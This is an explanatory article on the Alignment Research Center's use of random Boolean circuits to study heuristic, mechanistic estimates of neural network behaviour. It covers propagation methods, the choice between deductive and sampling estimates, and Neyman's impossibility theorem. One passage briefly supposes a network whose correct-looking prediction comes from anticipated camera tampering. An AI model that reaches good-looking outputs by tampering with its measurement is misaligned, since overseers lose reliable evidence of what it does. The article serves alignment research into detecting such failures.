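# Random boolean circuits as a test case for heuristic explanations of neural networks

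## Boolean circuits and the problem of explaining what they compute

A Boolean circuit is a fixed network of logic gates that turns input bits into output bits. Each gate applies a simple rule. AND returns 1 when both inputs are 1, OR returns 1 when at least one is, XOR returns 1 when exactly one is, and NOT flips a bit. Engineers use circuits to describe digital hardware, and theorists use them as a general model of computation. A circuit is fully specified, but its overall behaviour can still be very hard to predict. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, studies circuits, often ones drawn at random. Its aim is to work out what it would mean to explain the much larger computation in a trained neural network.

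### Circuits and acceptance probability

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines a circuit as an ordered list of nodes. An input node copies one of the n input bits, and a gate applies a Boolean operation to the values of two earlier nodes. The circuit therefore has no loops and can be evaluated in one pass through the list. The value of the last node is the output. The size of a circuit is the number of its gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output.

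The acceptance probability of a one-output circuit is the fraction of its inputs on which it returns 1, or equivalently the chance that it returns 1 when fair coin tosses set its input bits. A small example is a circuit with inputs z1, z2 and z3, in which one gate computes z1 OR z2, another computes z2 OR z3, and an AND gate combines the results.

| z1 | z2 | z3 | z1 OR z2 | z2 OR z3 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
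| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 in five of the eight rows, so the acceptance probability is 5/8. The circuit has size 3 and depth 2.

### Why the average is hard to get

Each additional input doubles the length of the table. A circuit with 100 inputs may have only a few hundred gates, but its table has 2^100 rows, about 1.3 × 10^30, and a machine that filled in a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years. Shortcuts exist for particular circuits, but nobody knows one that works for all of them, and complexity theory gives good reason to doubt that one exists. Even deciding whether the acceptance probability is above zero is the circuit satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so a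 fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Counting the accepted inputs exactly is at least as hard, and is among the hardest problems in #P, a class of counting problems.

An approximate answer takes much less computation. *Promise Problems Meet Pseudodeterminism* (2021) states this as the acceptance probability estimation problem: given a circuit, return a number that is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The obvious method, described in *Pseudodeterministic Constructions in Subexponential Time* (2016), is to run the circuit on random inputs and report the fraction it accepts. In the bound that *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) gives, the main term in the running time is the circuit's size times 1/ε², times a logarithmic factor, and no term grows like 2^n. Ten thousand random inputs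 will usually put the estimate within one percentage point of the true value, whether the circuit has 30 input bits or 3,000.

Sampling fails when the event of interest is very rare. Christiano and colleagues point out that it would take about 2^256 samples to tell an acceptance probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512. Their other objection, which is harder to make precise but matters more here, is that sampling does not explain why a circuit behaves as it does. Suppose that a circuit returns 1 on each of 1,000 random inputs. This is excellent evidence that it nearly always returns 1, better than most arguments could supply, but it does not show why. If somebody obfuscates the circuit, rewriting it so that its workings become unreadable while its outputs stay the same, the sampling estimate does not change, so it cannot have depended on how the circuit works. By contrast, a short proof that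 the circuit always returns 1 would have to identify the properties of the circuit that produce the result, and a reader could use it to alter the circuit while preserving those properties.

The problem with sampling is that it infers from inputs already tried to inputs not yet tried, whether or not those inputs are chosen at random. A program could take its test inputs from a fixed, random-looking list and return the same estimate every time, but we would learn no more about the circuit than we do from ordinary sampling. Christiano and colleagues think the distinction between this kind of inference and reasoning from the circuit's structure is important, though they admit that they cannot formalise it. Much of the later work depends on this distinction.

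### Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence

Number theorists already use arguments that fall short of proof but still seem to give a reason for their conclusions. For example, twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but mathematicians have a good idea of how many to expect. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and so is x + 2. The probability that both are prime is very hard to calculate. Under the presumption of independence, mathematicians treat two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to. This gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² that both are prime, and so about N/(ln N)² expected pairs up to N. That number grows without limit as N increases, so they expect infinitely many pairs.

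This is a heuristic argument, meaning a non-rigorous argument about a formal quantity. It can be revised when someone points out more structure. If x and x + 2 were unrelated, the chance that neither was divisible by 2 would be 1/4. But they are either both odd or both even, so the chance is 1/2 and the estimate must double. For divisibility by 3, independence gives 4/9, but the true chance is 1/3 because x has to leave remainder 2, so the estimate is multiplied by 3/4. The prime 5 contributes a factor of 15/16, and the product of these factors over all primes is about 1.32. The corrected estimate appears to agree with the counts that mathematicians have made, but they cannot prove that no further correction is needed.

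Such an estimate is uncertain for two reasons. The first is chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the uncorrected argument predicts about one twin pair, and the corrected one about one and a half. There are four, which is somewhat high but not high enough to cast much doubt on the argument. The second is that the argument may have missed something, and the probabilities it produces don't measure this. For example, the same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 also predicts infinitely many prime pairs, with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

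Some oversights are harder to spot than that one. Christiano and colleagues apply a similar argument to the equation a³ + b³ = c³ and find that it has solutions in positive whole numbers with probability 1, although it has none. The argument leaves out an algebraic identity that produces new solutions from old ones. Careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from smaller ones in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are no large ones either.

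A proof has to rule out every such surprise, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a heuristic argument only has to account for the structure someone has noticed. This makes heuristic arguments far easier to find, but leaves them permanently open to correction. Christiano and colleagues randomly sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could produce a heuristic argument they found convincing for more than 75% of them. They caution against taking this figure too seriously, and they are right to, because they were judging their own arguments by a standard they could not write down.

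The same reasoning carries over to circuits. In the three-gate example, each OR gate returns 1 with probability 3/4, so the presumption of independence gives a probability of 9/16 for the AND of the two, slightly below the true 10/16. The estimate is too low because z2 feeds both OR gates. We can correct it by considering the two values of z2 separately. When z2 is 1, the output is always 1, and when z2 is 0, the output is 1 a quarter of the time, so the average is 10/16.

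On a large circuit, the argument can be used to estimate things that neither sampling nor proof can settle. One example is whether any 256-bit input to SHA-256, a cryptographic function with a 256-bit output, produces all zeros. Treating the inputs to each internal operation as independent implies that each output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the output bits, and the outputs for different inputs, are also treated as independent of one another, the chance that such an input exists is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. A much better estimate would probably require a major advance in code-breaking.

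### What a circuit has in common with a neural network

A trained network is also an explicit list of simple operations. It repeatedly multiplies numbers by fixed weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. When it runs at finite precision on a digital chip, it is an enormous Boolean circuit. A person who has the weights can see every operation but lacks an explanation of why the operations together produce the network's behaviour.

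The quantities to be estimated are also similar for circuits and neural networks. A developer may want to know a network's average loss (the measure of error that training reduces) or the fraction of inputs on which its output would be catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* therefore uses one notation for both circuits and networks. A function with known parameters takes an n-bit string to a number, and the task is to find the function's average output over uniformly random strings. When the output can only be 0 or 1, that average is an acceptance probability.

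Developers now learn about these quantities mostly by running the network on examples. Christiano and colleagues worry that this works poorly for rare failures and for inputs unlike any in the test set, and that it cannot show when a network gives the expected answer for an unexpected reason. In their example, a network predicts that a camera will show a smiling face. It might do so because it predicts that a smiling person will be in the room, or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera, and the output alone does not reveal which. An algorithm must be able to use the explanation that ARC hopes for, but a human need not be able to follow it, and it might be as long as the network itself.

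Circuits are a good starting point because they are simple to describe but can be hard to analyze. Christiano and colleagues compare them to propositional logic, the logic of AND, OR and NOT, which students learn before they meet statements about "all" or "some". Estimating an acceptance probability is like checking a tautology, except that the question is how often a formula is true rather than whether it is true for every setting of its variables. If researchers cannot produce coherent estimates for circuits, they are unlikely to do so for arguments with more complicated parts. Circuits can also express a wide range of problems. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* uses the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is a sum of two primes. A circuit can check whether p + q equals a given even number and whether a times b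 differs from both p and q, so the conjecture can be restated as a claim about when such circuits return 1.

The comparison with neural networks is imperfect because the circuits in this work receive uniformly random bits as inputs, whereas a deployed language model receives whatever people type. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the Alignment Research Center's agenda, treats this difference as a separate problem on which ARC has spent very little time.

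### What randomness adds

Random circuits provide a baseline for judging whether a circuit's behaviour is surprising. Their gate types and wiring are chosen at random, so they have no built-in structure beyond the procedure used to generate them, and their typical behaviour is what a circuit does by default. ARC frames the puzzle of trained networks in the same way, as explaining why their loss is far lower than that of random networks.

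In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a circuit has 100 input bits, and a simple heuristic argument estimates its average output as 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. If the 2^100 outputs were separate coin tosses, their average would typically differ from 0.5 by about 4 parts in 10^16, so a gap of 0.01 is far too large to be chance. One possible explanation is that different gates reuse the same inputs, as in the three-gate circuit above. Another is that only ten of the hundred inputs affect the output. There would then be only 1,024 distinct cases, and the average of 1,024 coin tosses typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.016, so an average of 0.49 would be unremarkable. In that case, the explanation is that ninety inputs do not matter. The 0.01 gap itself has no further explanation, and the only way to find it is to run all 1,024 cases.

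Drawing circuits at random also makes the task less demanding, since a method that works on most random circuits doesn't have to work on one that someone has deliberately made unreadable. But the way circuits are drawn matters, because under some natural schemes most deep circuits return the same bit for every input, so a constant output is unsurprising.

### The line of work since 2022

In 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed estimating acceptance probabilities as a test domain. In 2023 researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectured that circuits with a certain wildly improbable property always have a short, checkable sign of structure. ARC published the conjecture in 2025 for reversible circuits, in which every gate is a bijection, as a formal version of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that outrageous coincidences in mathematics have reasons. In 2024 ARC's *Formal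 verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposed scoring explanations in bits, with a small circuit as the worked example. During 2025 the emphasis moved to a more measurable goal, the matching sampling principle that an estimator working from the structure of a computation should be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same computing time. The ARC talk *Low probability estimation* also records a move from random circuits to randomly initialised multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks before any training. ARC has since opened a public contest with AIcrowd to improve its estimators for these networks. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director still describes the purpose as finding explanations of network behaviour and using them to detect and address misalignment.

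It is not obvious what explaining a random circuit would show about a trained network, because a typical random circuit has little structure to explain. A good explanation of one may be little more than a careful application of the presumption of independence. Training puts structure into a network, which results in low loss. Success on random circuits might therefore mean that researchers have found the right default and need only add what training contributed, or that they have solved a problem that trained networks do not pose. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes that, for problems of detecting and using structure, ARC does not yet have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

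## Estimating a circuit's output from its structure

A heuristic estimator G is an algorithm that takes a formal quantity and any number of heuristic arguments about it, and returns an estimate of the quantity. Here the quantity is the acceptance probability of a circuit C, and G(C | π1, π2) is the estimate given the arguments π1 and π2. Christiano and colleagues model the definition on a proof checker, a program that takes a statement and a purported proof and tests whether the proof is valid. The checker leaves a statement undecided without a valid proof, but a heuristic estimator must return a best guess even when it has no arguments. It must also combine conflicting arguments, for example if Alice has a reason to think the probability is high and Bob has a reason to think it is low.

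The definition does not specify what form an argument takes or how G uses it. For circuits, the known methods propagate a summary of the gates' values through the circuit one gate at a time, and presume independence for whatever the summary omits. The methods differ in how much information the summary includes.

### Mean propagation

Mean propagation keeps one number per gate, the estimated probability that the gate's value is 1. It sets this probability to 1/2 for every input bit and calculates it for each later gate as if the gate's two inputs were independent. In the table, p and q are the probabilities that the inputs x and y are 1. The middle column gives each gate as an arithmetic formula on 0s and 1s, which the stronger methods need.

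| gate | as arithmetic | mean propagation |
|---|---|---|
| NOT x | 1 − x | 1 − p |
| x AND y | xy | pq |
| x OR y | x + y − xy | p + q − pq |
| x XOR y | x + y − 2xy | p + q − 2pq |

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the method's weakness with the circuit (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3). Each inner gate gets an estimate of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the outer gate gets 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But the circuit returns 1 exactly when all three bits are 1, which happens for one input in eight. As with the two OR gates earlier, the estimate is too low because the inner gates share an input.

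Mean propagation can also overestimate a circuit's output. Christiano and colleagues work through a circuit whose output is the XOR of two AND gates. Mean propagation assigns 3/8 to each AND gate and 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64 to the output, nearly twice the true value of 2/8. The estimate is too high because the AND gates share an input and so tend to have the same value, in which case XOR returns 0.

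All of these errors come from reusing input bits or gate outputs. If every input bit and every gate feeds only one later gate, the two inputs to any gate depend on separate bits, so they are independent and mean propagation is exact. The method also takes very little compute, since it needs only a single pass through the circuit.

### Covariance propagation

The covariance of two quantities, Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], is the amount by which the average of their product differs from what independence predicts, where E is the average over all inputs. Since AND multiplies 0s and 1s, the probability that X AND Y is 1 is exactly E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y). In the three-bit example, the inner gates A and B have covariance 1/16. Adding this to the 1/16 predicted by independence gives the correct probability, 1/8.

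Reading that covariance off the full truth table would defeat the purpose, because the table already contains the answer. Covariance propagation builds it up from the input bits instead. A fair bit has covariance 1/4 with itself (its variance), and two different input bits have covariance 0. For a gate that computes a product XY, the method estimates the covariance with any other value W as

Cov(XY, W) ≈ E[X] · Cov(Y, W) + E[Y] · Cov(X, W).

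Since A is x1 times x2, its covariance with x2 is 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/8. Since B is x2 times x3, its covariance with A is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16. The method computes its estimate without running the circuit on any input.

The rule is exact here, but in general it is a guess. The covariance of XY with W depends on how three values vary together, and the covariances of pairs don't determine that. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the values are jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a multidimensional bell curve. They introduce the method for arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply real numbers and receive Gaussian inputs. A boolean gate's value can only be 0 or 1, so its distribution is far from Gaussian. But the Gaussian has the greatest entropy of all distributions with given means and covariances, so using it assumes as little as possible beyond them.

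Christiano and colleagues report that covariance propagation often gives much more reasonable estimates than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, but they give no figures. They also say it is easy to construct circuits on which the method is worse than having no estimate. It can even return probabilities above 1. Suppose g is an OR gate on two input bits, so it is 1 with probability 0.75. ANDing g with itself repeatedly always gives g, so the probability should stay at 0.75. Covariance propagation gives 0.75 for two copies of g, but 0.84 for three, 0.98 for four and 1.16 for five. The method neglects a three-way term, which makes the covariance too large at each step after the first, and the errors build up.

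A circuit with m gates has about m²/2 pairs, so the running time grows with the square of the circuit's size. The sparse version of the method avoids this by tracking only some of the covariances. Here a heuristic argument π is a list of pairs to track, and the estimator sets all other covariances to 0. With an empty list, the method reduces to mean propagation and returns 1/16 for the three-bit circuit. A list containing the pairs (x2, x2), (x2, A), and (A, B) is enough to raise the estimate to 1/8. Given two different arguments, the estimator merges their lists, and the running time then depends on the size of the circuit plus the length of the merged list.

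### Three-way interactions and cumulants

Some structure does not appear in any pair of values. Let x and y be input bits, let z = x XOR y, and consider the circuit x AND y AND z. It never returns 1, because z is 0 whenever x and y are both 1. But any two of the three values are independent, and each value is 1 with probability 1/2. For instance, knowing x does not help predict z unless y is also known. Every covariance between them is therefore 0, and covariance propagation returns 1/8, the same as mean propagation. Analyzing the pairs more carefully would not help, because the estimates for them are already exact.

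Joint cumulants, written κ, extend the covariance to larger groups. Their definition says that the average of a product is a sum over all the ways to divide its factors into groups, where each way contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. For one quantity this makes κ(X) the mean, and for two it makes κ(X, Y) the covariance. Three quantities can be divided in five ways, so

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + Cov(X, Y)E[Z] + Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X] + κ(X, Y, Z).

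The third-order cumulant is therefore what remains of the average after subtracting the contributions of the means and covariances. In the XOR example, the left side is 0, the product of the means is 1/8 and the covariance terms are 0, so κ(x, y, z) is −1/8. Adding this to the earlier estimate of 1/8 gives the correct answer, 0.

As with covariances, the method has to derive this number from the circuit. Cumulant propagation uses the arithmetic form z = x + y − 2xy, which splits κ(x, y, z) into κ(x, y, x) + κ(x, y, y) − 2κ(x, y, xy). The first two terms are 0 because x and y are independent. A longer version of the product rule reduces κ(x, y, xy) to the variance of x times the variance of y, which is 1/16. Multiplying by −2 gives −1/8.

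A joint cumulant is 0 whenever its quantities split into two groups that are independent of each other, so a non-zero value indicates an interaction that involves all of them. This suggests a more general presumption of independence, under which the estimator sets a cumulant to 0 unless there is a reason to track it. Covariance propagation already sets all cumulants above the second order to 0, because it assumes a Gaussian distribution, which has none. Christiano and colleagues claim that defaulting to 0 is better than nothing and that an improvement is not obvious, but they do not think 0 is the right default in general. Like covariance propagation, the more general method can return probabilities below 0 or above 1. It is still unclear which rules a better estimator could satisfy.

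No fixed limit on cumulant order works for every circuit. For example, given k − 1 random bits and their XOR, any k − 1 of these k bits are independent, so the dependence appears only in the order-k cumulant. An estimator with correct values for every lower cumulant would still give 2^−k as the probability that all k bits are 1. The true probability is 0 if k is odd and twice the estimate if k is even.

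Tracking every group of gates soon takes too much computation, because the number of groups of k gates in a circuit with m gates grows roughly as m^k/k!. A circuit with 1,000 gates has about 500,000 pairs, 170 million triples and 41 billion groups of four. The remedy is again an argument that lists the groups worth tracking. The running time then grows roughly with the square of the list's length, which can reduce it from exponential to polynomial for high-order interactions. An argument might also specify the XOR of a particular large set of gates for the estimator to track, if that XOR matters to the output.

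Christiano and colleagues write that higher cumulants kept improving their estimates in practice, but they report no experiments. The published evidence comes from wide random neural networks, on which *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that cumulant propagation outperforms sampling. This result is much narrower than success on circuits in general, because someone can always design a circuit whose important interactions are high-order.

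### Deduction and projection

Wu's Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), describes a general form for such methods. Wu did most of the work as a visiting researcher at ARC. A deduction-projection estimator alternates between two steps. The deduction step computes exactly how the next part of the computation transforms the estimator's current description of the values. The result is usually too complicated to carry further, so the projection step replaces it with the closest member of some simpler family. Without the projections, the final answer would be exact but often infeasible to compute. The designer has to choose the family, a measure of closeness and a way to find the closest member.

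Mean propagation on the three-bit circuit fits this form. In the exact distribution after the first layer, A and B are both 1 with probability 1/8, only A is 1 with probability 1/8, only B is 1 with probability 1/8, and neither is 1 with probability 5/8. The simpler family contains all distributions in which the gates are independent. The closest member by the usual measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, makes A and B each 1 with probability 1/4. Both are then 1 with probability 1/16, which becomes the final estimate. The error comes entirely from the projection, which discards the dependence between A and B. In Wu's version of covariance propagation, the family contains all Gaussians, and the closest one has the same means and covariances as the exact distribution.

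Wu notes that, beyond the second order, cumulant propagation has no neat interpretation as projection onto a simpler family of distributions.

It is also unclear what fills the role of heuristic arguments, since a deduction-projection estimator does not take any as input. Wu suggests, among other possibilities, that the choice of family and projection fills it, because that choice determines which structure the estimate retains. If so, the estimator's designer has to know in advance which structure matters. Suppose that one layer of a circuit stores its input x along with a random-looking bit h(x), and the next layer recomputes h(x) and returns 1 if the two copies agree. The output is always 1. But if the family cannot express the relation between the stored bit and x, the projection replaces that bit with a coin toss independent of x, and the estimate falls to 1/2.

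### Very small probabilities

Structural estimates have their clearest advantage over sampling when a circuit almost never returns 1. Suppose a circuit computes the AND of 256 fair and apparently unrelated values. In one pass, mean propagation estimates the probability of a 1 as 2^−256, or as 2^−512 if there are 512 such values. Sampling cannot distinguish these two probabilities in practice. A structural estimate can also be revised in light of new arguments. If someone proves that two of the 256 values almost always agree, the estimate should rise to about 2^−255.

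Knowing part of a circuit's structure can also greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, the output is 1 only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. Estimating how often the output is 1 by direct sampling would take roughly 10^18 runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately and multiply the results, using about three million runs in total.

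Estimates based on a circuit's structure can still be badly wrong. Wu estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids, which amounts to estimating how often a circuit that checks a randomly filled grid would accept it. The nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must each contain every digit once. Treating these 27 constraints as independent gives an estimate of about 0.00003 valid grids in total. Wu then counts only the grids whose boxes are all correct, and treats the rows and columns as independent given that. This raises the estimate to about 15,000, but the true number is about 7 × 10^21, more than 10^17 times larger. Plain sampling would not help, because fewer than one random filling in 10^55 is valid, so a poor structural estimate may be the only one available.

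### Deductive and inductive estimates

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of a heuristic estimator does not rule out sampling, so they distinguish deductive estimators, which ARC now calls mechanistic, from inductive ones. A circuit's definition implies facts about it, such as that most of its input bits have no effect, and those facts determine what it returns on particular inputs. A deductive estimator derives such facts from the definition and uses them to estimate the average output. An inductive estimator, such as one that samples, uses observed outputs to predict the rest without identifying the fact responsible for them.

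As a rough test of whether a method is deductive, the Alignment Research Center suggests checking whether it avoids random and pseudorandom sampling. Being deterministic does not make a method deductive, since a program that takes its test inputs from a fixed list is still sampling. Wu adds that a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a long random-looking string, could make any sampling algorithm deterministic. A programmer would run the algorithm on the generator's output for every seed and average the results.

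A method can use some randomness and remain mostly deductive. Covariance propagation through a neural network requires solving a small problem for each pair of neurons, and these problems have no exact formula. Wu argues that solving them numerically, even with random samples, preserves almost all the benefits of a deductive estimate. Each problem has only two variables, so the samples can cover the whole space of possibilities, and there is little need to generalise to unseen regions.

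Wu notes that a proof can be scrambled so that it remains valid but looks the same as any other scrambled proof of the same statement with the same original length. Wu would not count such a proof as deductive, even though it is valid. Without a formal definition of "deductive", ARC's researchers rely on their own judgement of particular methods.

A deductive estimator may run the circuit on particular inputs and use each result to correct its estimate for that input. The average output is the sum of 2^n outputs divided by 2^n, so if an output was estimated as 0 and turns out to be 1, the estimated sum should rise by 1. This correction is valid whether somebody chose the input at random or picked it to mislead. An inductive estimator also revises its estimates for all the untested inputs. This usually changes the estimated average far more, but it is justified only if the tested inputs are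 representative.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates the contrast with an example. Mean propagation suggests that a function's average output is 0, and the estimator has no other information about the function's structure. The estimator then runs the function on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should now return 100/2^n, where n is the number of input bits, whereas a sampler would return 1. For n = 100, the mechanistic estimate is about 8 × 10^−29. Wu gives a similar example in which the default estimate is 1/2, and 100 runs barely change that estimate either.

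This seems unreasonable, because if a circuit returned 1 on only a tiny fraction of its inputs, 100 random draws would almost never all return 1. Anyone betting on the next random input would rely on the samples. Christiano and colleagues accept that random tests can be stronger evidence than an argument. They say that if mathematicians stopped finding twin primes beyond some point, the observations should eventually outweigh the heuristic argument that there are infinitely many.

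ARC replies that the explanation has to supply the missing reason. If the function always returns 1, ARC believes that a short explanation for this exists, and an estimator given that explanation can return 1. Without it, the estimator has no structural basis for connecting the 100 tested inputs with the rest. This makes sense if we read 100/2^n as a measure of how much of the function's behaviour the known structure accounts for, rather than as a bet. A large gap between that figure and the sampler's answer is then a good reason to look for undiscovered structure.

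A partial explanation can make the same 100 runs far more informative by showing that each run settles the output for many inputs. Suppose the estimator is told that, as in the earlier example, only ten of the circuit's 100 input bits affect the output. There are then 1,024 distinct cases, each covering 2^90 inputs. If the 100 tested inputs all belong to different cases, and the estimator assigns 1/2 to each of the other 924, its estimate is (100 + 462)/1,024, or about 0.55. This calculation still does not assume that untested cases resemble tested ones.

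The reply also assumes that an explanation exists and that somebody can find it. ARC says it believes the first but has not proved it. If some circuit always returned 1 but had no explanation short enough to write down, a mechanistic estimator with limited time could keep returning a number close to 0 indefinitely, while the sampler would be right.

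## Which rules a heuristic estimator can obey

Each propagation method works on some circuits and fails on others. A more principled approach is to write down rules that a good estimator's outputs should satisfy, then look for an algorithm that satisfies them. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues listed six such rules. An estimator should return the right value for a constant. It should be linear, so that its estimate for a sum is the sum of its estimates for the parts. It should respect proofs. Irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates, and neither should repeating or reordering the arguments. It should also follow the presumption of independence. They knew of no estimator that satisfied all six rules, and they could state the ones about irrelevance and independence only informally.

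By design, the six rules do not require each new argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, because a valid argument can move it further away. In the twin prime estimate, for example, the correction for divisibility by 2 is valid, but on its own it doubles the estimate, moving it further from the fully corrected value of about 1.32 times the original. The rules therefore concern whether estimates are consistent with one another and with the arguments, rather than how accurate they are.

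Even a sensible-looking estimator can be inconsistent. Suppose an estimator accepts proofs of upper and lower bounds as arguments and returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds. Let A and B be bits with such complicated definitions that nobody can prove anything about them except that each is 0 or 1. The estimator returns 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products is 1, so they add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2.

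### Three rules for circuits

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, turns part of this list into precise conditions on acceptance probabilities. Let p(C) be the true acceptance probability of a circuit C, let Π be a set of arguments, and let C[x = 0] be the circuit that results from fixing the input bit x to 0. An estimator G satisfies linearity if, for every circuit, input bit and set of arguments,

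G(C | Π) = ½ · G(C[x = 0] | Π) + ½ · G(C[x = 1] | Π).

True acceptance probabilities always have this property, but mean propagation's estimates do not. For the earlier three-gate circuit with inputs z1, z2 and z3, mean propagation gives 9/16, but its estimates with z2 fixed to 0 and to 1 average to 10/16.

Applying the rule to each input bit in turn shows that G(C | Π) must be the average of 2^n estimates, one for each complete input. Neyman does not require these estimates to equal the circuit's actual outputs. Running a circuit on one input is easy, but the estimator is meant to reflect the arguments in Π, which may not include that calculation.

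Respect for proofs means that anyone with a proof of a linear inequality between acceptance probabilities can quickly turn it into an argument that makes G's estimates satisfy the same inequality, whatever other arguments G receives. If G receives arguments made from proofs that p(C) is at most 1/2 and at least 1/2, it must estimate exactly 1/2. G may give different estimates for two circuits that compute the same function until someone supplies a proof that their acceptance probabilities are equal. The rule covers only linear inequalities because an estimate can reasonably violate other kinds of constraint. For example, 1/2 is still a sensible estimate when a proof shows only that p(C) is either below 1/3 or above 2/3.

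The remaining rule, 0-1 boundedness, requires every estimate to lie between 0 and 1. Covariance propagation breaks this rule, as in the earlier example where it returned a probability of 1.16.

### Why no fast estimator obeys all three

Neyman proves that unless P = PP, no polynomial-time estimator satisfies all three of linearity, respect for proofs and 0-1 boundedness. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. PP is the class of problems that amount to deciding whether a circuit returns 1 on more than half of its inputs. If the two were equal, polynomial-time algorithms could count exactly how many inputs make a circuit return 1 and could solve every NP-complete problem, which hardly any complexity theorist expects.

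The proof shows how to use such an estimator to count the assignments that make a 3-CNF formula true. A 3-CNF formula is an AND of k clauses, each of which is an OR of three variables, some of them negated, such as (x1 OR x2 OR NOT x3). This counting problem is as hard as any problem in #P.

Neyman starts with a formula in n variables and builds a larger circuit, D. D keeps the same variables in the same places but has 3k extra input bits that decide which of them to negate. It returns 1 if the resulting formula is true. Setting the extra bits to match the original formula's negations turns D back into that formula.

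The average output of D is easy to calculate, unlike that of the original formula. For any fixed values of the variables, random sign bits make all three terms of a clause false with probability 1/8. Each clause has its own sign bits, so all k clauses are true with probability (7/8)^k. This is a short proof that p(D) = (7/8)^k, so by respect for proofs it can be converted into an argument that fixes G's estimate for D at that value.

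Neyman then adds eight arguments for each clause, one for each setting of its three sign bits. Given those sign bits, exactly one setting of the clause's three variables makes it false. Fixing all six bits in this way makes D return 0 whatever its other inputs are, so a one-line proof forces G's estimate for the restricted circuit to be 0. The rest of the proof has four steps:

1. Take any complete input on which D returns 0. At least one clause is false, so the input belongs to one of the 8k cases above. By linearity, G's estimates for all the complete inputs in that case average to 0. By boundedness, none of them is negative, so they are all exactly 0.
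2. On any input where D returns 1, boundedness keeps the estimate at or below 1. G's estimate therefore never exceeds the true output on any input.
3. By linearity, the estimates for all complete inputs average to (7/8)^k, and so do the true outputs. Since no estimate is above the true output, and the averages are equal, every estimate must be exactly right.
4. Now fix the sign bits to match the original formula. By linearity, G's estimate is the average of outputs that are all correct, which is the formula's exact acceptance probability. Multiplying by 2^n gives the number of solutions.

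For a formula with 100 clauses, this takes 801 facts, nearly all of which state only that a particular clause is false. The three rules force the estimator to combine these trivial facts into an exact count. This conflicts with the original idea that an estimator should reflect the arguments it receives and leave the hard work of finding them to someone else.

### What giving up a rule costs

An estimator can satisfy all three rules by computing the whole truth table, but this takes exponential time. A fast estimator has to break one of the rules.

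Giving up respect for proofs makes the other two rules trivial to satisfy. An estimator that returns 1/2 for every circuit is linear and bounded, but it ignores its inputs. Requiring an estimator to respect only some kinds of proof would not help much either, because the theorem relies on proofs so simple that any useful estimator should respect them.

An estimator that doesn't have to be linear can assign the circuits mentioned in its proofs values between 0 and 1 that satisfy all the proven inequalities, and return 1/2 for every other circuit. This is fast, but the estimate for a circuit could contradict the estimates for its two halves, much as the estimates for the four products above added up to 2.

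Neyman gives up boundedness and constructs a polynomial-time estimator, G_lin, that satisfies the other two rules. It first checks the proofs and collects the inequalities they establish. It then adds the equations that must hold between restricted versions of the same circuit, and uses linear programming to find values that satisfy all the inequalities and equations. Finally, it builds a simple model of the circuit by giving a weight to each restriction mentioned in the proofs. The model's output on an input is the sum of the weights of the restrictions that the input satisfies, and the estimate is the model's average output.

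The smallest interesting case of Neyman's construction shows how G_lin escapes the theorem. Suppose that the formula has two clauses with no variables in common. D then has 12 input bits and 4,096 complete inputs. Given the 17 facts from the proof, G_lin's estimates for these inputs can be worked out by hand:

| clauses that are false | number of inputs | output of D | estimate by G_lin |
|---|---|---|---|
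| none | 3,136 | 1 | 63/64 |
| one | 896 | 0 | 7/64 |
| both | 64 | 0 | −49/64 |

The estimates average to 49/64, as they should. Among the inputs on which a given clause is false, the negative estimates cancel the positive ones, so the average is 0 and G_lin respects all 17 proofs. But its estimate for every individual input is wrong. Rounding the negative estimates up to 0 wouldn't fix this, because it would raise the average over the inputs on which a given clause is false to about 0.1, which contradicts a proof.

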